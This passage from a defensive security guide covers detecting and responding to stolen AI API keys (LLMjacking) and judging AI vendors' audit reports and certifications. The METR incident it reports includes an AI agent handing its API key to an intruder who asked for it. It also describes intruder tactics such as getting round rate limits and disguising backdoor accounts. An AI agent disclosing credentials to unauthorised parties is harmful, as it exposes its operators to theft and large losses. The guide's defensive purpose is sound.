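| Mass use began | On the fourth day | After seven days |
| Calls | About 800,000 in 30 hours, roughly 90% successful | About 1.7 million in 13 hours, more than a million successful |

The second key appeared in what looked like a reseller's pool, and all of its mass traffic came from one address. It had some restrictions, which Infobae doesn't specify. They may explain some of the failed calls, but the theft was still worthwhile for the thief. Together, the two keys ran up more than $100,000 in charges at list prices.

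If the first company had revoked its key on the day of the test, the thief would have got almost nothing. With daily checks of the usage records, the first company would have had about three chances to catch the theft before the mass use began, and the second company about seven. If they had relied on a monthly bill, neither company would have caught it before then.

Larkfield can't rely on getting several days, because two keys are a small sample and other thieves have moved faster. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 tried to create more keys and switch on more AI services as soon as it had access, and quickly ran up over $100,000, according to passages of Google's report quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Delays can also be longer, so two weeks without visible misuse after a leak don't show that a key is safe. Wiz's *Cloud Threat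 Highlights* describes access tokens stolen in May 2026 that intruders used weeks later, and Wiz believes these intruders were not the original thieves.

Attackers nearly always test a stolen key early, whatever they do with it afterwards. In 2025, the security vendor Entro deliberately posted working Amazon keys on public sites. The keys gave access to a few chosen services, including AI models, and Entro recorded every attempt to use them (Entro Security, *LLMjacking in the Wild*). Attackers began probing after 17 minutes on average and after 9 minutes at the fastest (GBHackers, 2025). Because the keys were public, these figures apply better to a key committed to a public repository than to one taken from a platform's database.

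### A run of breaches with no single known attacker

The platform that lost Wiz's two keys was one of many affected. Wiz published a list of nine incidents on 30 October 2026 and kept adding to it. The first nine ran from Fireworks AI on 6 October to Northflank on 30 October. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* later counted 15.

There is little evidence, beyond their similarity and timing, that a single gang carried out the month's many attacks. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of a swarm of AI agents, but anyone can run agents, so this doesn't connect the three attacks. OpenCode and CommandCode blamed people who wanted to distil a model, which means training a new model on the answers of a better one. Railway suspects that buyers wanted its customers' keys for the same purpose, but it hasn't established whether its intruder also ran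 the resale services. A common market for stolen keys would be enough to attract several unconnected groups at once.

Larkfield should replace a key that may have been stolen without waiting for an attribution, or even for the investigation to finish. Northflank told its customers to assume that every environment variable had leaked and to revoke their credentials while it was still investigating. Replacing a key that turns out to be safe takes an administrator perhaps half an hour.

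### Signs in the quiet period

A spending alert would probably miss a thief's first test of a stolen key. One group that collected keys from public GitHub repositories sent requests small enough to stay below victims' alert thresholds, according to Help Net Security. The low traffic that follows can also be hard to distinguish from normal use. Larkfield translates about 300 letters a day, so 14 extra calls would raise the total by less than 5%, which is within ordinary variation. An extra 120 calls would raise it by 40%, which might prompt somebody to investigate.

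| Sign | When it can first appear | Harmless cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A request from an unfamiliar address | First test | The application's outgoing address has changed |
| A request missing from the application's own log | First test | The application retried a request and logged it once |
| A request of only a few words | First test | An automatic check that the service is running |
| Refused requests | First test, if the key has restrictions | A faulty new release |
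| A model the company doesn't use | First test or mass use | An engineer's experiment |
| A new key, or an AI service that someone has just switched on | Before mass use | A change that a colleague approved |

For Larkfield the second sign is the most useful, and it is very easy to check. The application counts the requests it sends with the live key, and a small program compares this count with the vendor's usage record each morning. If the application sent 300 requests and the vendor counted 314, 14 came from somewhere else. The check works regardless of the requests' size or origin, provided the application counts its retries. A company whose engineers all share one key can't do this, because nobody knows how many requests to expect.

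An unfamiliar address is only a lead when several services share the same outgoing addresses, according to a Railway warning relayed by menow.fr. But Larkfield's live application sends everything through one fixed address, so any other address in its records should be investigated immediately. If the vendor enforces an address restriction, the thief's test will fail, but Larkfield should still treat the key as stolen, because the thief has it and may be looking for a machine from which it works.

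One strong sign of theft is a single home IP address trying the keys of several unrelated companies within moments. Only the vendor could see this pattern, because each company sees just one odd request on its own key. Larkfield can ask whether its vendor looks for this pattern and whom the vendor would call on finding it.

Larkfield also has to watch its cloud account. In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders used stolen access keys to turn on AI services that had been off, so a company that has never used its cloud provider's models can still get a bill for them. Larkfield runs its own model on rented machines and buys translations elsewhere, so it should block the provider's model services by policy and set an alert for any attempt to enable one. Limits on each identity are not a substitute for this block. TechRadar quotes Google on an intruder who got around rate limits by continually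 creating and deleting service accounts, and who tracked the cost on the victim's billing page.

### Three weeks at METR

In March 2026, someone stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do, and METR didn't notice for about three weeks. The thief used the key to spend credits worth roughly $600,000. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR lost no cash, but it also had no bill that could have revealed the theft.

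METR (2026) describes the theft of an API key from one of its researchers, who was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine and controlling them through a web page. The page was deliberately open to the internet, behind a Google login, but a mistake in the code, most of which AI had written, silently disabled the login. METR suspects that the attacker found the page by searching lists of newly registered websites for words connected with AI. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, which the agent supplied, and also added a login key to the machine for later visits.

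METR had monitoring, but three things blunted it:

- Its evaluations use so many tokens, and produce so many spurious errors, that heavy traffic and rate-limit warnings looked normal.
- The internal usage dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the vendor had refused for exceeding the rate limit.
- Nobody was paying for the tokens, and the key had no spending limit because none was available for keys of that kind.

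Larkfield can detect a stolen key much more easily than METR can, because its translations cost about $12 a day and hardly vary. A research team or software company with irregular usage would do better to give each project its own key and ask the project's owner to explain any increase. METR eventually worked out that the traffic belonged to no evaluation, but it could have done so earlier if each evaluation had had its own key.

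Once METR had traced the leak, it revoked all the researcher's access, copied the machine's disk for investigation, replaced every credential found there and wiped the researcher's laptop. An outside security firm, Calif, checked METR's finding that the thief had taken only the one key. METR has since added spending alerts where vendors allow them and now reviews applications before researchers put them on the internet.

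### What an hour costs

The fastest theft that Google and Mandiant described fed the mixer Jet Night. The thief made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, and they cost the victim nearly $1 million:

$1,000,000 / 8 hours = $125,000 an hour

For comparison, Sysdig warned in 2024 that LLMjacking could cost a victim over $46,000 a day, or about $1,900 an hour. METR's average was lower still: $600,000 over 21 days, which is $28,600 a day or about $1,190 an hour. The table applies both rates to the same four defences, assuming that the thief spends evenly and the vendor allows the spending to continue.

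| What ends the theft | Loss at $125,000 an hour | Loss at $1,190 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A $5,000 cap that stops requests at once | $5,000, after 2.4 minutes | $5,000, after 4.2 hours |
| The same cap, when the vendor counts charges 10 minutes late | About $26,000 | About $5,200 |
| A person who revokes the key after 30 minutes | $62,500 | About $600 |
| A person who reads the bill after 24 hours | $3 million | $28,600 |

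Half an hour is a fast response for a small company, especially at night, but the Jet Night thief would still have cost it $62,500 by then. A cap that stops requests works even when no one is awake. A daily bill is nearly useless against a theft that fast, because the real one ended in less than eight hours. The $3 million in the last row is an extrapolation, three times the largest total that Google and Mandiant reported for any victim.

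A person who responds promptly can limit the loss from a slow thief better than a spending cap can. The thief at METR would have needed more than four hours to reach a $5,000 cap, while someone who noticed the first unfamiliar requests could have stopped the theft after a loss of $600. A slow thief could also stay below a daily cap indefinitely. Larkfield's live key has a cap of $30 a day and normal use of $12, so a thief could take $18 a day, or about $540 a month, without interrupting the translations. The morning comparison of request counts would reveal the theft.

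The number of calls is a poor guide to their cost. Jet Night's supplier cost the victim about $2 per call, while Wiz's two keys were used for some 1.7 million successful calls at a little over $100,000, or about 6 cents each. Alerts should therefore measure money or tokens, and request counts are best reserved for finding traffic that shouldn't exist at all.

### The response, in order

Suppose that on a Tuesday morning the counts differ by 14. An administrator at Larkfield finds that the extra requests came from an address nobody recognises. She should then do the following:

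1. Revoke the key at the vendor.
2. Create a new key with the same limits and save it in the secret store.
3. Restart the application so that it fetches the new key, and check that a translation works.
4. Look for other copies of the old key.
5. Go through the logs, starting from the earliest moment the key could have leaked.
6. Remove any accounts, keys and services that the intruder created.
7. Claim a refund.

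A planned replacement starts with creating the new key, so that the service never stops. In an emergency, revoking the old key has to come first, because the intruder can keep running up charges until then. At Larkfield, this stops the translations until step 3 and delays a few letters. A company whose customers would notice the interruption might reasonably create the new key first if a low cap already limits the loss. Either way, she shouldn't put the new key on a machine that the intruder may still control. If the theft could have started on an application machine, Larkfield should build a new machine from a clean image before step 3.

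Step 1 has to happen at the vendor, because the vendor checks each incoming request against its own record of valid keys. Deleting the key from a hosting platform, a configuration file or the secret store removes one copy but doesn't change that record, so the thief's copy still works. Infobae reports that Fireworks warned its customers about this after its breach and told them to revoke the key with the company that had issued it.

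For step 4, if the vendor records refused requests, their source addresses can help locate any forgotten copies of the old key. The thief may have found the key in one of those places, and could find the new one there too.

Step 5 should cover the whole period of exposure. In Wiz's first case, a search that began with the surge of traffic would have missed the three days of small tests before it, which were the best evidence of when the key leaked. menow.fr relays Railway's advice to search the cloud's audit logs for new resources, keys and accounts, as well as changed permissions and unusual spending. Replacing the key only stops the thief from using the old one again, and doesn't show what the thief already did with it.

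### Tokens that outlast the key

If the thief stole a cloud credential instead of a vendor key, revoking it may not end the thief's access immediately. Cloud services check a short-lived token's signature and expiry time, but they may not check whether the key used to obtain it still exists. A Google Cloud token can keep working for an hour after its key is revoked, which could cost $125,000 at the Jet Night rate.

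Disabling the whole service account is faster, and it can disrupt legitimate programs less than an administrator might expect. Larkfield's four serving machines could keep summarising letters while their cloud identity was disabled, because the weights were already in memory, as long as none of the machines had to restart. An administrator who knows this beforehand can disable the account without consulting colleagues first.

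### What an intruder leaves behind

Larkfield's vendor key can only generate text, so a thief can't use it to create new keys or users. The administrator still has to check the vendor account for keys and users she doesn't recognize, in case the thief got in with an employee's login.

An intruder with a stolen cloud credential can leave far more to remove. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a case that Mandiant investigated in 2026, in which a developer had accidentally exposed a GitHub token. An intruder used the token to enter the company's Google Cloud account and build an AI system there at the company's expense. He switched on Google's Gemini Enterprise service, installed a LiteLLM gateway, opened it to the internet and changed the firewall to let traffic through. He also created a service account with permission to edit almost anything, and exported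 its key. Later he requested a larger GPU quota, started several big machines and ran a model over the company's own data.

Revoking the GitHub token would not have undone any of this. The intruder could have returned with the exported key, and the machines would have kept running up charges. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* recommends ending active sessions and replacing exposed credentials before starting to clean up. Otherwise the intruder can rebuild what the administrator removes.

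Larkfield can't reliably identify what an intruder created by name. One of the backdoor accounts in Google's report was disguised as an internal tool for reducing cloud bills. Larkfield should list everything created since the earliest possible date of the theft and ask a named colleague to vouch for each item. Before deleting a machine nobody claims, it should copy the disk, as METR did. The copy may show what else the intruder took, and it can support a claim for a refund.

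### Getting the money back

Whether a victim gets a refund depends largely on who issued the key. iTnews reported that after the Railway breach, Amazon and Google began paying refunds, OpenRouter refused to, and Anthropic was still discussing the matter when Railway published its report.

Larkfield will probably have to bear the loss itself if one of its engineers commits a key to a public repository. The company should read the vendor's terms on unauthorised use before a key leaks, and set the spending cap at an amount it could afford to lose.

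A claim will be stronger if the administrator saves the usage records before the vendor deletes them. She should send the vendor the time of the first request Larkfield didn't make, the addresses involved, the time she revoked the key and several months of ordinary bills. Larkfield's normal charges are $12 a day, so the thief's share of the invoice is easy to work out. If the key used free or prepaid credit, as at METR, she should ask the vendor to restore the credit, since there may be no charge to reverse.

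## Reading a vendor's audit reports, certificates and questionnaire answers

Larkfield can limit, monitor and revoke its own API key, but it has no control over how the vendor protects the servers that receive the Portuguese letters in readable form. Few vendors would let a customer of its size inspect those servers, so it has to rely on documents written by outside auditors and by the vendor itself.

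Suppose the vendor's translations often get insurance terms wrong, and the vendor offers to fine-tune its model for Larkfield on 20,000 old letters with corrected translations. The vendor would then hold a large archive of claims and model weights trained on it. Larkfield asks for evidence of good security, and the vendor sends a SOC 2 Type II report, two ISO certificates, a penetration-test summary and a completed AI security questionnaire.

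### Who stands behind each document

| Document | Who stands behind it | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I report | A licensed accounting firm | The vendor's security measures were suitably designed on one date | Whether staff followed them afterwards |
| SOC 2 Type II report | A licensed accounting firm | The measures were suitably designed and worked over a period | Systems outside the scope, and everything after the period |
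| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body | The vendor manages information security in the way the standard requires | How well any one measure works |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The vendor has a system for governing its AI work | Most details of technical security |
| Penetration-test summary | A security firm hired by the vendor | What the testers found on agreed targets in an agreed time | Other targets and later changes |
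| AI security questionnaire | The vendor | What the vendor claims | Whether the claims are true |

A SOC 2 report covers the measures, or controls, that a service company uses to protect its customers' information. According to Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*, a Type II report typically covers six or twelve months, and customers who ask for "a SOC 2" usually mean this type. Young companies often start with a Type I report. A vendor may send a SOC 1 report by mistake. According to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022), that report covers controls that affect customers' financial statements.

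Many vendors advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", though no such certificate exists. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), says that a SOC 2 report contains a licensed accountant's opinion, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The AICPA sets the standards for these reports and represents the accountants who sell them, so she has reason to speak well of the reports. Accountants call the work behind them "attestation", which is unrelated to the hardware attestation described earlier.

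ISO, the international standards organisation, publishes the standards but doesn't issue the certificates. A separate certification body audits the company, normally issues a certificate for three years, and returns for shorter audits in between. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to assess its security risks, choose controls to deal with them, and keep checking and improving the result. The certificate is usually a page or two long and lists the offices and services it covers. Larkfield should also ask for the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the vendor has chosen and its reasons for leaving others out, but neither document contains test results.

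ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes it as a standard that sets requirements and high-level control objectives for governing AI. A vendor could meet it with careful procedures for assessing a new model's effects and still give too many engineers access to customers' tuned weights. Larkfield should treat the certificate as a sign that somebody at the vendor is responsible for AI risks, and look elsewhere for evidence about access.

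In a penetration test, a vendor has testers attack its own systems to find weaknesses. The vendor usually keeps the full report secret because it describes those weaknesses, and gives customers a summary with the number of problems found and fixed. "No critical findings" means little without a list of the systems tested. If the testers only attacked the vendor's public website, they didn't learn whether one customer can reach another's data. Larkfield should ask whether the testers had an ordinary customer account, whether they used it to attack the translation service, and whether they retested the repairs.

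### An imaginary SOC 2 report, from front to back

A Type II report includes the auditor's opinion, a formal statement by the vendor's management, a description of the system, and the tests with their results. The AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) has all four, though it allows companies to arrange the description in different ways. The full report goes only to readers who know enough about the service to understand it, so Larkfield will probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor offers a SOC 3 report instead, Larkfield should decline it, because this public version leaves out the tests.

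Larkfield's security officer opens the vendor's report on 30 November 2026 and works through it in this order.

**The auditor.** She has never heard of the accounting firm that signed the opinion, so she looks up its licence and its record in peer review, in which other accountants inspect a firm's work. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) mentions an AICPA database that shows each firm's peer review status and the date of its latest review. Plante Moran is an audit firm and gains from such comparisons, but the check is free.

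The opinion is unqualified, which means the auditor found the controls good enough overall, though some tests may still have failed. A qualified opinion would mean that at least one important requirement wasn't met, and she would read about that requirement first.

The report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, a period that ended five months ago. The October attacks on AI hosting platforms all happened after it ended, so she asks the vendor whether any of them affected it and what it has changed since June. The vendor can offer a bridge letter, in which its management states that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has checked that letter. She also asks whether the next audit period starts on 1 July 2026, because an auditor would then eventually examine those five months too.

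**The systems covered.** The description lists the translation service, the customer website and the servers that run them. It doesn't mention the fine-tuning service Larkfield wants to buy, which the vendor runs on a separate group of machines with its own staff accounts. The auditor's opinion therefore doesn't apply to fine-tuning, and the salesperson's assurance that "we are covered by SOC 2" was true only of the translation service.

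The scope also specifies which of five subjects the auditor examines: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and whether the system processes data correctly. The vendor's report covers security and confidentiality. An insurer that sends the vendor personal details should ask why the report leaves out privacy, although the reason may be harmless, such as cost.

**Excluded subcontractors.** The vendor rents its servers from a large cloud provider, which auditors call a subservice organisation. Under the inclusive method, auditors examine the subcontractor's controls as well as the vendor's. Under the carve-out method, they leave the subcontractor's controls out, but Schneider Downs' *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports* explains that the system description must still state what the subcontractor does and which kinds of controls the vendor expects it to have.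 The vendor's report uses the carve-out method, so Larkfield needs the cloud provider's own SOC 2 report to find out whether those controls exist. The company that rents the vendor its fine-tuning machines isn't in the report's list of subcontractors because the fine-tuning service is out of scope.

**Duties left to the customer.** The report lists "complementary user entity controls", which are things the auditor assumes customers do. This vendor's customers must remove the accounts of people who leave, keep their API keys secret and review who has administrator rights. Real reports have the same section, including those of the British cloud company ANS (2025) and of ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI contract software. The security officer finds that a Larkfield administrator who left in March still has an account on the vendor's website. No control at the vendor would have caught that,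 since the vendor doesn't know who works at Larkfield.

**Tests, exceptions and replies.** The longest part of the report is a table with a row for each control. Three of its rows look like this:

| The vendor's control | What the auditor did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff need a second factor to log in to production servers | Inspected the login settings and watched an engineer log in | No exceptions |
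| The vendor closes a leaver's accounts within one working day | Compared leaving dates with account records for 25 of the year's 310 leavers | Three exceptions: accounts stayed open for 4, 9 and 31 days |
| The vendor deletes stored prompts after 30 days | Asked the head of engineering | No exceptions |

The last row is the weakest of the three, although it looks clean, because the auditor accepted the engineer's answer without looking for an old prompt in the database. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that a rushed report may rely too heavily on this kind of inquiry. Larkfield would learn more from a row that showed a small exception found by a real test.

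In its reply to the three exceptions, management says that a new personnel system had failed to notify the IT department of departures. It adds that the vendor repaired the connection on 15 January and that none of the three people logged in after leaving. The explanation is believable, but auditors normally don't test management's replies. The security officer therefore asks for the login records of the three accounts and a list of every account closed since the repair, both of which the vendor can produce in an afternoon.

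### What a sample of 25 can show

Three failures among 25 leavers is a rate of 12%, but the rate among all 310 may be quite different. If the auditor chose the 25 at random, the result is consistent with a true failure rate of about 3% to 31%, at 95% confidence. That means about 8 to 97 of the year's leavers kept their access too long.

That range excludes failure rates that would make the auditor's result unlikely. At a true rate of 2.5%, only about one in 40 samples of 25 would have three or more failures, and at 31%, only about one in 40 would have three or fewer.

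A control that sometimes fails can also produce a clean result. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all 25 cases pass is (1 − p)²⁵, which is 5% when p is about 11%. A control that fails for one leaver in ten would pass the test about one time in 14. The table gives the highest failure rate that a clean random sample still allows, again at 95% confidence.

| Cases tested, with no failures | True failure rate could still be up to |
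|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The top row applies to the vendor's repair. Suppose that 12 of the 25 people left after 15 January, and that the vendor closed all their accounts on time. This is encouraging, but it could also happen if the repaired system still misses one leaver in five. The complete list of closed accounts is much better evidence, and checking it takes little effort because a computer can compare everyone's leaving and closure dates.

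These figures assume random selection. If the vendor's staff chose which 25 records to show, the calculation doesn't work, because they could have avoided the bad ones. The figures also describe how often a control fails, which may matter less than a single serious failure. If one of the 310 leavers could still read customers' letters, a random sample of 25 would have had an 8% chance of including that person.

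Sample size matters less for an automatic control, such as a login page that requires a second factor. The software should treat everyone the same way, so an auditor can learn a lot from one careful test and a check on who can change the settings.

### The allegations against Delve

These calculations assume that an auditor actually did the tests. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits, of faking them. The post (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*) alleges that the company produced false evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and used audit firms that signed whatever they received. The post does not prove these claims.

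IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports the accusations, which cover SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and treats them as unproven. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, which relays an article in the business magazine Inc., adds that the alleged scheme gave hundreds of customers the appearance of compliance, that Delve disputed aspects of the claims, and that the matter was still developing. The AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* carries a notice that the institute is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. The institute promises to act against any members who broke professional standards and to help state regulators deal with unlicensed firms.

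Other accountants had complained about a related problem before the allegations against Delve. Dozens of companies now sell software that gathers audit evidence, and some promise a report within weeks or even hours. Some also bring in the accounting firm, which may depend on them for future customers. An auditor from the firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that some high-volume providers recognisably used a template, and that any five of their reports were the same apart from the client's logo. He competes with those providers, but a customer can check his claim by comparing reports.

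The software can collect account records directly from a company's systems, which is more reliable than using screenshots, so its use isn't a bad sign in itself. But it is a problem if the software company controls the audit. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about agreements that limit their freedom to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report problems. Larkfield can ask the vendor which software it used, who introduced the auditor, and whether the auditor could get evidence from outside that software.

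Peer review is getting stricter, too. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers have learned that inspecting one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they suspect a problem, they may now compare about five files from different partners of a firm. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across different clients mean that the firm didn't follow the standards. The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of such reviews directly on 1 June 2026, so a firm last reviewed in 2024 has not yet been through the new procedure.

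Larkfield can make this comparison on a smaller scale if another of its suppliers uses the same auditor. Shared headings don't prove anything, since the contents pages of the ANS and ContractPodAI reports have several in common. But if the reports for a payroll company and an AI vendor list the same risks, the same tests and the same 25 samples, Larkfield should ask for the underlying evidence on a few controls. It should do the same for any vendor whose audit went through Delve, because the allegations alone don't show whether a particular report is false.

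IANS notes that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves face legal liability and attention from regulators, so Larkfield has a practical reason to examine vendors' certifications closely.

### The AI questionnaire and the STAR for AI levels

The last document in the vendor's folder, a questionnaire called the AI-CAIQ, deals directly with AI. In it, the vendor explains how it meets the AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls published by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit. Version 1.1 of the matrix has 247 controls, and Bregkou, who works for the CSA, counts 320 questions in the matching questionnaire. Larkfield should start with the 13 controls in the model security section, which include protecting weights and preventing unauthorised access to models.

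Vendors with very different practices can answer "yes" to the same question. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives "Implement model integrity checks" as an example of a control. One vendor could answer yes because its servers block any model without a valid signature from loading, and another because an engineer compares hashes once a year. For the few answers that matter most, Larkfield should ask what the vendor does, who does it and when it was last done.

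The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also runs a public register, STAR for AI, where vendors can publish their answers and show how much outside checking they have had. Its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the choices. The final row comes from the CSA's guide to submitting certificates, which mentions this option but doesn't cover it.

| Listing | What lies behind it |
|---|---|
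| Level 1, self-assessment | The vendor's own answers, with no outside audit |
| Level 1, "Valid-AI-ted" | The vendor's own answers, which have also passed an automated check |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 27001 route | An existing security certificate, extended with the AI matrix |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 42001 route | A certificate for AI management, extended with the AI matrix |
| STAR for AI Attestation | A SOC 2 examination combined with the AI matrix |

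The meaning of Level 2 has changed since the scheme began in October 2025. In May 2026, Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) described it as an ISO 42001 certificate plus the CSA's automated scoring. By October, a vendor could use an ISO 27001 certificate instead, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026). Larkfield therefore can no longer tell from a Level 2 badge alone whether anyone has certified how the vendor manages AI.

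Larkfield may also be unable to tell from a vendor's Level 2 status whether a person tested the AI controls. According to Security Boulevard, an auditor examined the management system, but scoring software alone could have checked the answers about AI. The CSA, however, describes Level 2 as independently assessed. Larkfield should ask who the assessor was and which AI controls the assessor tested.

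An ISO 42001 certificate covers only part of the CSA's matrix. By the CSA's count, the standard fully covers 145 of the 247 controls, partly covers 97 and doesn't cover five, though the CSA has an interest in finding gaps that its matrix fills. Even for the 145, the standard sets general objectives, which vendors can meet with much stronger or weaker measures.

The register is useful even if Larkfield's vendor isn't on it, because Larkfield can compare the vendor's answers with any that listed companies have published. Security Boulevard names Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk among the early entrants, and reports that Microsoft and Zendesk reached Level 2 within weeks of the launch. If a large competitor explains in three sentences how it separates customers' data and Larkfield's vendor has written "industry standard measures", it's worth calling the vendor to ask what those measures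 are.

### Questions the documents often miss

None of the vendor's papers settles the four questions that matter most for the fine-tuning offer.

| Question | An answer that isn't enough | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights tuned on our letters? | "Access follows least privilege" | The roles with read access, the number of people in each, and a month of access logs for a test model |
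| How do you store our keys? | "Keys are encrypted at rest" | A description of the storage method, and the list of programs and people who can recover a key |
| What separates us from other customers? | "Each customer has a separate account" | A diagram of what customers share, and a penetration test between two customer accounts |
| How long do you keep our letters? | "We delete prompts after 30 days" | The settings for each place that stores them, the backup schedule and a recent deletion log |

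**Tuned weights.** A questionnaire answer about protecting weights may cover only the vendor's own model. Weights tuned for customers are often adapters kept in a separate store, where support staff can open them to investigate complaints. The best evidence would come from Larkfield holding the master key in its own KMS, because Larkfield's log would then record each time the vendor unwrapped the data key. If the vendor runs tuned models in protected memory, hardware attestation could also provide evidence of which program received the weights.

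To check Larkfield's API key, the vendor needs to store only a hash of it. When a request arrives, the server hashes the key in the request and compares the two hashes. A thief who copies the vendor's database then can't use the hashes to make requests, provided the keys are long and random. Larkfield can partly test whether the vendor does this by checking whether the vendor's website can display an old key in full. If it can, the vendor has stored the key in a recoverable form. Showing the key only once is consistent with storing only a hash, but doesn't prove it.

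Hashing won't work for a key that the vendor has to use. If the fine-tuning service needs a credential to fetch the 20,000 letters from Larkfield's bucket, the vendor must be able to read that credential, just as Railway had to be able to read its customers' variables. Larkfield should upload the letters itself or grant access that expires the same day.

**Separation.** Customers of an AI service typically share machines. One server may hold a general model in memory and apply each customer's adapter to that customer's requests, so a programming mistake could send one company's letter to another company's adapter. The vendor should be able to show a test that it runs before every release to try to cause this mistake. With the vendor's permission, Larkfield can also open two accounts and try to read the files in one with the key of the other. If the key works, that is reason enough to reject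 the vendor, but a key that doesn't work is only weak evidence of good separation.

**Retention.** A vendor can keep copies of a letter outside its main database, such as in error logs, support tickets and a separate store for investigating abuse. Backups can keep it longer. If the vendor deletes a letter after 30 days but keeps each backup for 35, a backup made on the last day preserves the letter until day 65. At 300 letters a day, the vendor could hold about 19,500 of Larkfield's letters at any time, rather than the 9,000 implied by its 30-day answer. Larkfield can't confirm deletion from outside, so it needs the vendor's records and a contract that states how many days the vendor may keep letters.

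The documents are good enough for Larkfield to keep buying translations while the vendor answers the questions about leavers and stored prompts. They do not justify handing over the archive. The vendor could include the fine-tuning service in its next audit, but that report would not appear before the summer of 2027. Until then, Larkfield could hire an outside firm to examine just that service, though this may cost more than better translations are worth. Larkfield could also send the vendor a list of insurance terms with their correct Portuguese equivalents, which contains no customer data and might fix most of the errors.

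## Judging a vendor beyond its own documents

Larkfield can check some of its vendor's claims itself, using its existing paid account and public pages. The checks take an engineer about a day. They cover only a small part of the vendor's security, but the vendor can't make the results look better beforehand, as it can with its answers to a questionnaire.

### Tests on Larkfield's own account

Many countries forbid probing someone else's computers without permission, so the engineer uses the service as any customer would and doesn't scan the vendor's servers or try to reach other customers' files.

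Her first test measures how long a revoked key keeps working:

1. She creates a spare key with a spending cap of $1.
2. A script sends a very short request with this key every five seconds and notes whether the vendor answers.
3. She revokes the key on the vendor's website and writes down the time.
4. The script runs for another hour. The last successful request shows how long the key outlived its revocation.
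5. She repeats the test from a machine on another continent, because a vendor's servers in each region may keep their own temporary list of valid keys.

At the rate of the Jet Night theft, a ten-second delay costs about $350 and a ten-minute delay about $21,000. Larkfield's $30 daily cap keeps its own loss small in either case. But if the key still works after an hour, the first step of Larkfield's response plan takes at least that long to stop a thief.

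She then adds a test user, creates a key under that user's name, removes the user and checks whether the key still works. Some services cancel the key along with the user, while others attach it to the company's account and leave it working. Either is acceptable if Larkfield knows which to expect when somebody leaves.

To test the logs, she sends 20 requests, three of which the vendor should refuse: one for a forbidden model, one from a forbidden address and one above the rate limit. She checks whether all 20 appear in the usage record, how long they take to appear, and whether each entry lists the time, key, source address and token count. Larkfield's morning comparison of request counts depends on this record. If the vendor shows only a daily dollar total, Larkfield can notice a theft but can't tell where the requests came from.

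She spends a few more minutes in the account's settings, checking whether she can require a second factor from every user and whether there is a record of who created each key and who changed the retention setting.

### Past incidents and suppliers

A vendor's published incident reports can show how it handled past incidents. For example, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, which customers can subscribe to through a feed, describes a fault that sent a limited number of responses from certain third-party models to the wrong recipients. Google discovered the fault on 23 September 2025 and published the bulletin four weeks later, on 21 October. An empty incident page is hard to interpret, because the vendor may have had no incidents, noticed none or published none.

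A useful incident report explains how the intruder got in, what they reached and what the vendor has changed. The hosting platform Zeabur published one after an attack on 27 August 2026. Lin, writing for the company, traces the attack from a flaw in one customer's public service through four system boundaries to the production database, and admits gaps in how Zeabur stored its internal credentials. Zeabur had an outside security firm review the report and accepted claims from customers whose AI keys had been misused.

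Vendors also differ in whom they warn after a breach. Braintrust, which stores customers' AI keys, had a breach in May 2026. According to SecurityWeek, it alerted the administrators of every organisation with a stored key, although it had confirmed only one affected customer and three others had reported suspicious spikes in usage. Larkfield should look for a vendor that does the same.

Many vendors publish a list of their subprocessors, the other companies to which they pass customer data. The *Trust Center* of Modular, a company that runs AI models, gives each subprocessor's role and location. For example, it lists Amazon for cloud infrastructure and HydraHost for GPU resources, both in the United States. Larkfield should save a dated copy of its vendor's list and compare it with the subcontractors in the SOC 2 report. The company that rents fine-tuning machines to the vendor was missing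 from that report, but it ought to appear on the list.

Even a supplier that never handles customers' messages can leak something useful to an attacker. OpenAI used an analytics company, Mixpanel, on the website where customers manage their API accounts. On 9 November 2025, intruders at Mixpanel exported names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI suffers a data leak after third-party analytics vendor Mixpanel was compromised*. They got no chats or API keys, but they could use the data to send convincing fake security warnings to customers, some of whom presumably had administrator rights.

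### Leaked secrets, and who answers when told

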